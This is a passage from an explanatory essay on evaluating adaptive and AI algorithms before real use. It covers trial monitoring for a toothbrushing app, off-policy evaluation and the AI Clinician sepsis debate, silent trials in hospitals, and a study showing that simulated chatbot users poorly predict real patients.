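The testbed could not show the effect of late prompts because it did not model when prompts arrived or when people brushed. Any prompt a simulated person received came before the chance to brush, and the real algorithm assumed the same order when it learned. If a timely prompt added 10 seconds of brushing, a late one added nothing, and about half were late, the algorithm would have estimated an effect of only about 5 seconds and might have treated the messages as weak.

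### Algorithm fidelity

Trella and colleagues use the term "algorithm fidelity" for the requirement that an algorithm protect participants during a trial and produce data that researchers can use afterwards. An algorithm that learns very well can still fail at either task. For example, it might send someone so many prompts that they delete the app, or lose the records needed to find out whether the prompts helped.

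Saving the probability used for every decision is particularly important. Suppose the algorithm sends more prompts in the evening, and people brush longer in the evening anyway. A simple comparison would make the prompts look effective even if they did nothing. If researchers know that a prompt had a 70% chance of going out on one occasion and a 40% chance on another, they can weight the sessions to correct for this. The Oralytics team also saved the algorithm's inputs, the code version and the random seeds so that they could reproduce its decisions.

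The monitoring system sorted problems into three levels. Red problems, such as an unreasonable number of prompts, harmed participants' experience or the data. Yellow problems kept the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green problems needed documenting for the later analysis. A fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one, because people still get a reasonable treatment while engineers work on the fault. Staff also checked daily how many prompts each person was getting.

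Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that the checks never found an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside its limits. This is reassuring about the software, but it doesn't show whether the limits were right, since a person can find a permitted number of prompts annoying.

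### Did the algorithm learn anything?

After the trial, the team built a new simulator from the data of the 72 participants. This one was based on real responses to prompts, and it reproduced the overall figures closely. People skipped 47.3% of simulated sessions and 47.7% of real ones, and the sessions they didn't skip averaged about 131 seconds in both. However, the team assumed that a prompt could never reduce the brushing that followed it, because a negative effect seemed nonsensical. People do sometimes react badly to nagging, and this simulator cannot represent someone who skips brushing because a prompt has just irritated them.

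The team used it to check the decision to pool everyone's data. Over 500 simulated repeats of the trial, the pooled algorithm averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing per session, counting skipped sessions as zero, and individual learning averaged 69.4. For the quarter of people who brushed least, the two were practically the same. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worth it. It did no harm on average, but a third of a second is a tiny benefit, much smaller than the 4 to 6 seconds the first testbed had shown for the linear model. The comparison isn't exact, because the reward and the starting estimates changed between the two tests. Still, the first testbed ranked the two approaches correctly, though it seems to have greatly exaggerated the difference.

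A harder question was whether the algorithm had learned anything real. For a given situation, the team tracked

predicted advantage = (estimated extra seconds from a prompt) / (standard deviation of that estimate)

after each weekly update. In some situations this rose steadily, which looks like learning. But it can also happen by luck. The algorithm reuses all its old data every week, so a few good brushing sessions after early prompts will affect every later estimate.

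To tell the two apart, the team used resampling. They changed the simulator so that prompts had no effect in the situation they were checking, reran the whole trial 500 times, and recorded the predicted advantage each time. If the curve from the real trial looked like the simulated ones, there was no reason to think the algorithm had found a real effect.

The team checked 16 situations and highlighted three:

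| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | After resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor recent brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Looks real |
| Morning, nearly ideal brushing, more prompts, app opened | Prompts don't help | Looks real |
| Morning, poor recent brushing, more prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Probably chance |

Without this check, a graph of the third result would have looked convincing. The check has limits, though. If prompts did nothing anywhere, about one situation in 16 would still stand out at the usual 5% level, and the simulated trials are only as realistic as the simulator. But the check takes little effort, and any team that reports that its algorithm "learned" during a trial should probably run it.

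### The missing main result and the second phase

None of this shows whether the prompts made people brush better. The trial's primary analysis, which Trella and colleagues left for a later publication, is supposed to answer that by comparing sessions after a prompt with sessions without one. Gullapalli and colleagues, writing two years after the trial ended, report how well the prompts were timed but not how they affected brushing.

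The second phase is a randomised trial, which can also compare people who get the prompts with people who don't. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027. Everyone gets the toothbrush and the app, but only one group gets personalised coaching.

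In this phase, the algorithm no longer learns whether to send a prompt. It sends one in each half-day with a fixed probability of 50%, and learns only when to send it:

time of prompt = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty of the prediction

The system sends the prompt shortly before brushing to people with regular habits, and earlier to people who are less predictable. The constant α sets how much the timing favors early prompts over late ones.

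Gullapalli's team tested this rule on the first trial's records before using it. For the half-days when people brushed, they calculated how often a prompt would have come within the three hours before brushing. The figure was 42.5% with the times people had given and 52.4% with learned times. Among the first 20 people to finish the second phase, the figures were 48.8% and 58.8%, again a gain of about 10 points. With a five-hour limit, the gain estimated from the records was nearly 18 points, and the gain in the new trial was 14.

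This prediction held up much better than the one about pooling, most likely because the records showed when people brushed, which was exactly what the team needed, and nobody had to guess how people would respond. The new figures may still slightly overstate how well the learned times did. Half of those times came with a real prompt, which could itself have led someone to brush soon afterwards, while the times people had given served only as a comparison. The gain is also an average, and for one participant with a very irregular routine, the learned times did worse than the original ones.

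### Two more trials

MiWaves was meant to help people aged 18 to 25 reduce their cannabis use. *reBandit* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned trial of 120 people over 30 days, with the algorithm deciding twice a day whether to send each person a message. The trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 people. A third study, ADAPT, is meant to help people in cardiac rehabilitation stay active. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes its algorithm and testbed. The trial is due to start in autumn 2026.

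| | Oralytics | MiWaves | ADAPT (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using the algorithm | 79 | 122 | About 75 |
| Time per person | 70 days | 30 days | 36 weeks |
| Reward | Brushing, minus a penalty for prompts | Engagement with the app | How people feel about being active |
| Learns from | Everyone together | Everyone, with personal adjustments | Each person, starting from earlier data |
| Updates | Weekly | Daily | Weekly |

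MiWaves found a middle way on pooling. Its model gives each person i the parameters

θᵢ = θ_pop + uᵢ

where θ_pop is shared by everyone and uᵢ is that person's own difference. If people turn out to be alike, the estimated differences stay small and the algorithm mostly pools. If they vary a lot, it relies more on each person's own data. In a testbed built from an earlier study, this did at least as well as the usual algorithms, and its lead grew as the team made the simulated people more different from one another.

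The algorithm's reward was engagement, scored from 0 to 3, rather than cannabis use. Ghosh and colleagues chose it because researchers can't judge the messages afterwards unless people stay engaged. That is sensible for a pilot, but people could earn a high score by using the app without using less cannabis.

The MiWaves team had learned from Oralytics and wrote more detailed automatic checks. The trial still had faults that no model of cannabis use would include. On the first day, staff removed some participants who had signed up fraudulently, but nothing updated the algorithm's list of participants, so one participant got the message decision meant for another. Engineers fixed the fault within a day. The cloud computer also ran short of memory twice, which crashed the algorithm and its database, so the team added an alarm for low memory.

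The monitoring system classed the mix-up between participants as yellow because it was a fault in how the algorithm worked. That seems fine for messages about cannabis. In a system that doses insulin, the same fault would give one patient another patient's dose, so the levels have to depend on the treatment as well as the type of fault.

ADAPT had a better starting point than Oralytics. In an earlier trial, the app had sent activity suggestions at random, so the team could estimate people's responses from data. But the reward is harder to learn from, because the algorithm makes up to 12 decisions a week and gets one survey score at the end, if the person fills in the survey.

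The testbed also left out many participants from the earlier trial. Of the 43 who had completed its 12-week active phase, Liu's team excluded eight for missing data and seven because their scores were always near the top of the scale. That left 28, none of whom had dropped out. A model can't be fitted to missing data, and the team considered the high scorers less typical of the people the algorithm is for. But an algorithm will have the least data on people who skip surveys or don't wear the tracker, and people who already enjoy exercise have little to gain from suggestions that may annoy them. If such people join the new trial, the simulator will have provided little evidence about how the algorithm treats them.

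Each simulated trial drew 75 people from these 28, so most appeared more than once, and simulated 36 weeks from 12 weeks of data. As a check, the team compared people's real measurements with the simulator's 95% ranges. On average, 90% to 98% of a person's measurements fell inside them. This is a fairly weak test, because the team had fitted the simulator to the same measurements.

Liu and colleagues then compared five versions of the learning algorithm with a coin toss, in worlds where suggestions had a small, medium or large effect. Only one version beat the coin toss. It splits the weekly score among the 12 decisions, using clues such as how many steps the person took after each suggestion. Its advantage was small in the medium world, which was fitted to the data, and clear only in the world where the team had increased the effect.

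The team chose that version for the trial. It was the reasonable choice, although the best of several candidates in a simulator usually looks a little better than it is. The simulator also doesn't fully reproduce late data from trackers, surveys and the app, so the team is relying on monitoring and on fallback rules that keep the last working version when a weekly update fails.

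## Evidence from patient records and silent running

The simulators for insulin, brushing and exoskeletons all included guesses about how people would respond to an algorithm. Developers can avoid some of these guesses by testing on real patients without letting the algorithm affect their care. They can use the records of patients whom doctors have already treated, or run a silent trial on current patients with the algorithm's outputs hidden.

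Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) to keep blood pressure up. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and practice varies widely. Intensive care units (ICUs) record a great deal about their patients, which makes those records an attractive place to look for the answer.

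### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from data collected under another. Here the first policy is the algorithm's and the second is the doctors'. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whom doctors happened to treat as the algorithm would have. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

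V = (1/N) Σₙ wₙRₙ

wₙ = Πₜ π_alg(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doc(aₜ | sₜ)

V is the estimated value of the algorithm's policy, N is the number of patients, and Rₙ is patient n's total reward, such as +100 for surviving and −100 for dying. π_alg(a | s) is the probability that the algorithm would take action a in state s, and π_doc(a | s) is the same probability for the doctors. Π denotes the product of the ratios for all of a patient's decisions.

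Reweighting patient records works well for a single decision. If doctors gave the algorithm's preferred treatment to one in four similar patients, each patient who got it counts four times, to also represent the three who got something else.

When treatment involves a series of decisions, few records match the algorithm's choices at every step. Suppose each patient's stay involves 10 decisions, the algorithm always recommends one action at each, and doctors choose that action half the time. The chance that a record matches throughout is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Every other record gets a weight of zero, because the doctor at some step chose an action the algorithm never would. Out of 10,000 records, only about 10 contribute to the estimate. If two of those 10 patients died, the estimated death rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

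The basic formula can also produce estimates outside the possible range. Each matching record has a weight of 1,024, so 13 matching survivors would give a score of 133 on a scale that stops at 100. Researchers therefore often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the estimate within the scale but introduces some bias. In the example, this estimate is the average result for the matching patients.

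| How often doctors choose the algorithm's action | Matches in 10,000 records, 10 decisions | Matches in 10,000 records, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 282 | 8 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,216 |

Patient records can test a policy that differs only slightly from what doctors already do, but they contain less evidence about policies that would change care more.

Gottesman's team found the same problem in real data. They trained a sepsis policy on most of a group of 19,275 ICU patients and tested it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 of the test patients had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

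The team also scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, which appeared to beat all the others under one standard method. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched this policy, and doctors had mostly left them untreated because they were less ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) proposes a sepsis policy but does not score it this way, for much the same reason.

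### Hidden confounding

More records would help with the shortage of matches, but not with hidden confounding. A hidden confounder is something missing from the data that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and confused, but nobody records it.

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the data, but doctors can see that 100 of them are much sicker. A drug would cut the death rate from 50% to 40% among the sicker patients and from 10% to 8% among the others. Doctors give it to 90 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others. About 37 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 14 of the 100 untreated ones. An algorithm trained on these records would learn that the drug more than doubles the risk of death, when it actually reduces the risk by a fifth in both groups. Training on ten million such records would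 produce the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error. Importance sampling wouldn't correct the estimate, because its weights use only what is in the record.

Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can prove that a dataset includes every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether it does. They also found that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm learned to recommend an option that doctors had hardly ever tried.

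### The AI Clinician

The most famous algorithm of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They used records of 17,083 ICU admissions at a Boston hospital, divided into four-hour steps. A clustering program sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states, and the team sorted the treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. By counting how patients moved between states after each treatment, they built a simple simulator of sepsis and calculated which treatment policy gave the best survival in it. They repeated this process 500 times and kept the policy whose estimated performance had the highest lower confidence limit on records held back from training.

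The team tested that version on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, the doctors scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician scored 84.5. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The team concluded that the AI Clinician's choices were "on average reliably higher" in value than those of human clinicians, but said the system needed prospective trials.

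The score of 84.5 is hard to believe. The policy's rewards were discounted by 1% per step, and stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. A policy that saved every patient would score about 87, so 84.5 would mean that fewer than 2% died. Even without the discount, a score of 84.5 would mean that about 8% died. The actual death rate in those hospitals was 16.4%, and according to the paper, new sepsis treatments had uniformly failed to reduce deaths over the previous 10 to 15 years.

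The lower death rate among patients with matching doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman's team plotted deaths against the gap between the actual and recommended doses for three policies, including one that chose at random and one that never treated anyone. All three appeared to do best where the gap was zero. For the policy of never treating, the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive larger doses. The AI Clinician grouped doses in a similar way, so its result may have the same cause. Komorowski and two colleagues on the AI Clinician knew about the problem because they had co-written Gottesman's paper.

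Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed another warning sign in the published results, where giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the scoring method ignored difficult patients whenever the algorithm disagreed with the doctor, while the doctors' own score included those patients' deaths. They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can crash and recover with a vasopressor within one step, so the record shows a normal average pressure and a vasopressor dose. An algorithm could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

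Jeter's team tried to rebuild the system and showed one patient whom their version left untreated through hours of low blood pressure. This example was the weakest part of their case. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter's team had used their own model and only a small fraction of the original data, and that one patient proves little.

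The rest of the reply is less convincing. Komorowski's team agreed that the no-drug policy scored well because only the healthiest patients matched it, but argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out one bias, but it doesn't show that the few patients who matched the AI Clinician were typical. The team also noted that in two-thirds of the states, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action. That makes each recommendation less unusual, but a record has to match at step after step to carry much weight. Their simulator predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, close to the actual 22.5%, but this doesn't show what would happen under a different policy.

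Both sides agreed on the practical question. The reply described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

In January 2019, Gottesman, Komorowski and others published short guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare, advising researchers to check whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many records are relevant to the new policy, and whether the policy will behave as intended in future patients. The longer 2018 paper also recommends staying close to what doctors already do and having clinicians inspect the policy at every stage. Inspection matters because arbitrary choices can change the recommended treatments. When Gottesman's team sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatments.

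### A safety case for sepsis

Even when patient records can't provide a reliable estimate of the death rate under a new policy, they can show whether it makes recommendations that doctors consider dangerous. This evidence can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. England's National Health Service (NHS) requires one for its health IT systems.

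Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, built one for a related sepsis algorithm, focusing on the danger of sudden changes in vasopressor dose. In their planned workflow, the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, then makes a final decision. Researchers can measure how often the advice changes a doctor's mind, including for the worse.

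Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did similar work on the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Experts defined four hazards, and the team counted how often doctors had chosen the hazardous action in situations where each hazard could arise.

| Situation | Hazardous action | Times the situation arose | How often doctors took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
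| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Highest level of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Highest level of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

Doctors took one of these hazardous actions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079. The team then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous action, which reduced the number to 18,929.

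This is more useful than a single overall score, because a doctor can examine and dispute each hazard. But the improvement is modest. The retrained version still recommended actions that its designers called "obviously" dangerous almost 19,000 times, even in its training data, where a learned policy should perform best. A fixed rule could have blocked all of them, but it would also have blocked any that were right for reasons missing from the data. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors probably took some of these actions deliberately, for instance by leaving low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient. In such cases, hidden confounding makes the doctors' decisions look more dangerous than they were.

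The team also scored the policies by off-policy evaluation. The doctors got 0, the original AI Clinician 99.5 and the retrained version 90. If the scale was the same as before, a score of 0 would mean that half the doctors' patients died, compared with 18.9% in the original Boston data.

### The AI Clinician meets live patients

After the work on records, the AI Clinician team planned two tests in British ICUs. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes the first, a "shadow mode" test at two NHS trusts in which the doctors on duty would not see the recommendations. Off-duty ICU doctors reviewed batches of patient data instead. According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registration of the second test, the first test allowed the team to develop software to connect to live records and to check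 the algorithm's safety on current British patients.

The second test was to put the AI Clinician on bedside computers in four ICUs to find out whether a large randomised trial was feasible. It was expected to have 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. Imperial College London's registry entry gives dates of February to June 2023, but it was last updated on the planned start date, and the study's status is now "unknown". No results seem to have appeared, and eight years after the original paper there is still no public evidence that following the AI Clinician's advice helps or harms patients.

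In intensive care, very few promising models are even tested in routine care, according to a doctor writing in the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026).

Other researchers have studied how doctors react to such advice without using it on patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a study of when clinicians accept recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician, using an interface that showed historical patients. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a protocol from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a "Turing test" in which clinicians try to tell an algorithm's treatment plans from human ones. Passing would show that the plans look reasonable, but not that they work, particularly if the algorithm is supposed to improve on what doctors do.

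### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, the algorithm receives the same live data it would receive in normal use, but researchers hide its outputs from the treating staff and later compare them with what happened. They can measure accuracy, how early each prediction comes, how often data are missing, how many alerts staff would have received, and whether the algorithm does worse for some groups of patients. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that a hospital can use the trial to choose its risk thresholds and check that the system fits its workflow.

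*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On old records, the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

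The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys. The AUC fell to 0.50, and at the team's chosen threshold, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

The team first suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause turned out to be the image files. The old images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before feeding them to the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

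That figure alone was weak evidence because the team had found the fix using the same data. So they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients. The AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model used age and side.

The original test could not have caught this fault because the team had set aside a random 20% of its old data for testing, and those images had the same format as the rest. If the model had gone straight into use, doctors might have sent many healthy infants for invasive tests, or more likely stopped using it within a week.

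Records can also hide timing problems. The data behind the AI Clinician listed each laboratory result under the time staff took the sample, so the algorithm sometimes used results that doctors could not have seen yet. In a silent trial on live data, the algorithm would not have had those results yet either.

### Epic's sepsis model and the case for local testing

A model that works in one hospital can do badly in another. The best-known example is a sepsis alarm from Epic, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' medical records. The alarm estimates a patient's risk of sepsis but, unlike the AI Clinician, doesn't recommend treatment. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before any large independent test appeared.

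In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

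These results come from one hospital, and the model may have done better elsewhere. That uncertainty is a reason to test locally, since no hospital could have known in advance how well the model would perform there. A few months of silent running would have given Michigan its own figures for missed cases and false alarms before any nurse received an alert.

Epic has since revised the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. Training on local data should help, but it gives each hospital a different version, and each version needs its own test.

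Relying on doctors' orders can make a model look better than it is. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, an alarm adds little. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the earlier Epic model again at Michigan. When they counted only predictions made before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as a coin toss. A silent trial can reveal this only if researchers compare the time of each alert with the time staff first acted, because the AUC alone doesn't include that comparison.

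### The 2026 review and CANAIRI

Most published silent trials seem to report little beyond figures like the AUC. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in February 2026, searched for work from 2015 to 2025. According to its preprint, the search found 891 articles, of which 75 qualified. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the algorithm's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients at the time, and those that did varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also paid relatively little attention to how staff would use the system.

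Seventy-five published silent tests in a decade is a small number, considering that the FDA alone has cleared more than 1,500 devices with machine learning. Companies and hospitals may run many more without publishing them, but other hospitals can't learn from unpublished results.

There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The review is part of Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group that is writing guidance. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. That seems reasonable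 for alarms and diagnostic tools, where a silent trial costs little and can reveal faults like the one in Toronto. Passing such a trial would prove much less about an algorithm that chooses treatments.

### What silence leaves out

A silent trial can test a diagnostic model fairly, because surgery or later scans usually show whether the kidney was obstructed. With a treatment algorithm, it can't show what would have happened if the doctor had followed a different recommendation. If the AI Clinician recommends a vasopressor and the doctor gives fluid, the patient's outcome shows only how the fluid worked. Researchers still face the problem of off-policy evaluation, but they have fresher data and can ask the doctor why they chose fluid, which may uncover a few hidden confounders.

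Silent running also doesn't show how an algorithm's errors would build up. Suppose the propofol controller would give slightly too much sedative at each of 20 steps. In a silent trial, the patient receives the anaesthetist's doses instead, so the controller starts every step with a well-managed patient and each excess looks negligible. In real use, the excesses would add up, and the controller would have to cope with a deeply sedated patient, a situation that might never have come up in the silent trial.

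Silent running also leaves learning untested, because the algorithm's outputs are hidden. Oralytics learned from how people brushed after it sent them prompts, so it would have had nothing to learn from if those prompts had been hidden. A silent hospital algorithm could keep learning from doctors' decisions and their results, but not from the effects of its own recommendations. An update could then lead it to prefer a treatment that no doctor in the trial had given.

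In a silent trial, staff don't see the algorithm's advice, so they can't react to it. Researchers can count false alarms, but they can't learn whether a nurse would ignore a real alarm after a night of false ones, or whether a tired doctor would accept a bad dose because the algorithm suggested it. They can study these reactions only by showing staff the output, either in simulated cases or in supervised use.

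Patients in a silent trial come to harm at the same rate as in ordinary care, even if the algorithm's hidden recommendations include a fatal dose every day. Researchers might spot such a dose in the stored outputs and stop the project, which is a strong reason to run the trial. But if every stored dose looks sensible, they still don't know how often those doses would harm patients.

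## Simulated users and real users of conversational AI

A sepsis alarm can run silently because hiding its output doesn't change the patient's care. This doesn't work for a chatbot conversation, because a user's second message usually responds to the chatbot's first reply. Developers who want to test a whole conversation before release therefore need a stand-in for the user.

Behind a chatbot is a language model, a learning algorithm that developers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then train further with rewards for good answers. In the terms of robotics, the user is the environment that the model acts on. The probability of any particular conversation is

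P(conversation) = Πₜ P_user(uₜ | hₜ) × P_model(rₜ | hₜ, uₜ)

where uₜ is the user's message at turn t, rₜ is the model's reply, and hₜ is everything either of them has written before that turn. After the last turn the user decides what to do, and bad advice does most of its harm through that decision.

### What the standard tests leave out

A question benchmark leaves out P_user. MedQA, the most widely used one in medicine, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, where the pass mark is about 60%. The question writer has already picked out the relevant symptoms, described them in medical language and supplied the possible answers. The model replies once, and nobody acts on the reply.

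In a scripted case, developers give the model a description of somebody's problem and ask what that person should do, sometimes with further messages written in advance. The description can include irrelevant details, as a real patient's story would. But the script stays the same whatever the model replies, so a question from the model about whether the person's neck is stiff goes unanswered unless the script already covers it.

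A simulated user restores the exchange between user and model. One language model gets a description of a person to play and trades messages with the model under test until the simulated user reaches a decision. This can be repeated thousands of times. However, it replaces P_user with a second model's imitation, so the reality gap becomes the difference between how that model writes and how people do. People leave things out, ask about the wrong symptom, misread the answer or give up halfway.

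### The Oxford study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of test with a randomised experiment in which people worked on the same medical problems.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency care). In each, a person at home must choose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best choice. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the team combined their lists.

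Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK took part online, each working through up to two scenarios. The team randomly assigned them to four groups: 340 people used OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 used Llama 3, 314 used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers, and the other 301, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home. For most of the control group, that was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 answers, and in each answer the participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice.

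The team also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times and searched the participants' conversations for the conditions the models mentioned.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when tested alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when tested alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

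People using the models did much worse than the models alone. In each of the three groups that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the answers in the model groups named one, about 47% did in the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

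On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation with users. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read, the user's first message left out necessary information. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

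The second loss came after the model had named a relevant condition, when many users left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked both of them how the headache began. Some conversations went better. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, for example, the user steered it back to the right conclusion.

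### How badly the tests predicted the people

For the benchmark comparison, the team chose 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. The model's MedQA score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for choosing care in 26. This is unsurprising, since the exam is easier. The bigger problem is that the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

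GPT-4o played all the simulated patients. It was instructed to act as if it had no medical knowledge, use plain language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. It held ten conversations for each combination, 300 in total, and then answered the same questions as the participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants.

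The team then fitted a line for each model across the ten scenarios:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

If the simulated patients predicted people well, b would be close to 1. For the level of care, b was 0.33 ± 0.25 with GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 with Command R+. When simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 6 to 10 points better. For naming conditions, b was −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help identify the scenarios that people struggled with. Many robot simulators at least rank policies correctly, but these simulated patients were poor at ranking scenarios by how well people did on them, and three models are too few to tell whether they would rank models any better.

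The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. If ten different people each had a 43% chance of choosing correctly, roughly the study's average, they would all be right or all be wrong about 1 time in 260. Ten conversations with the same simulated patient therefore provide little more information than one, and even a thousand wouldn't add much.

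This matters for safety because the users most likely to be harmed are often unusual, such as one who forgets to mention that a headache was sudden. A developer could instruct simulated patients to be forgetful, frightened or impatient, and that would probably help. But as with domain randomisation in robotics, designers can vary only what they have thought of.

### Would a newer model do better?

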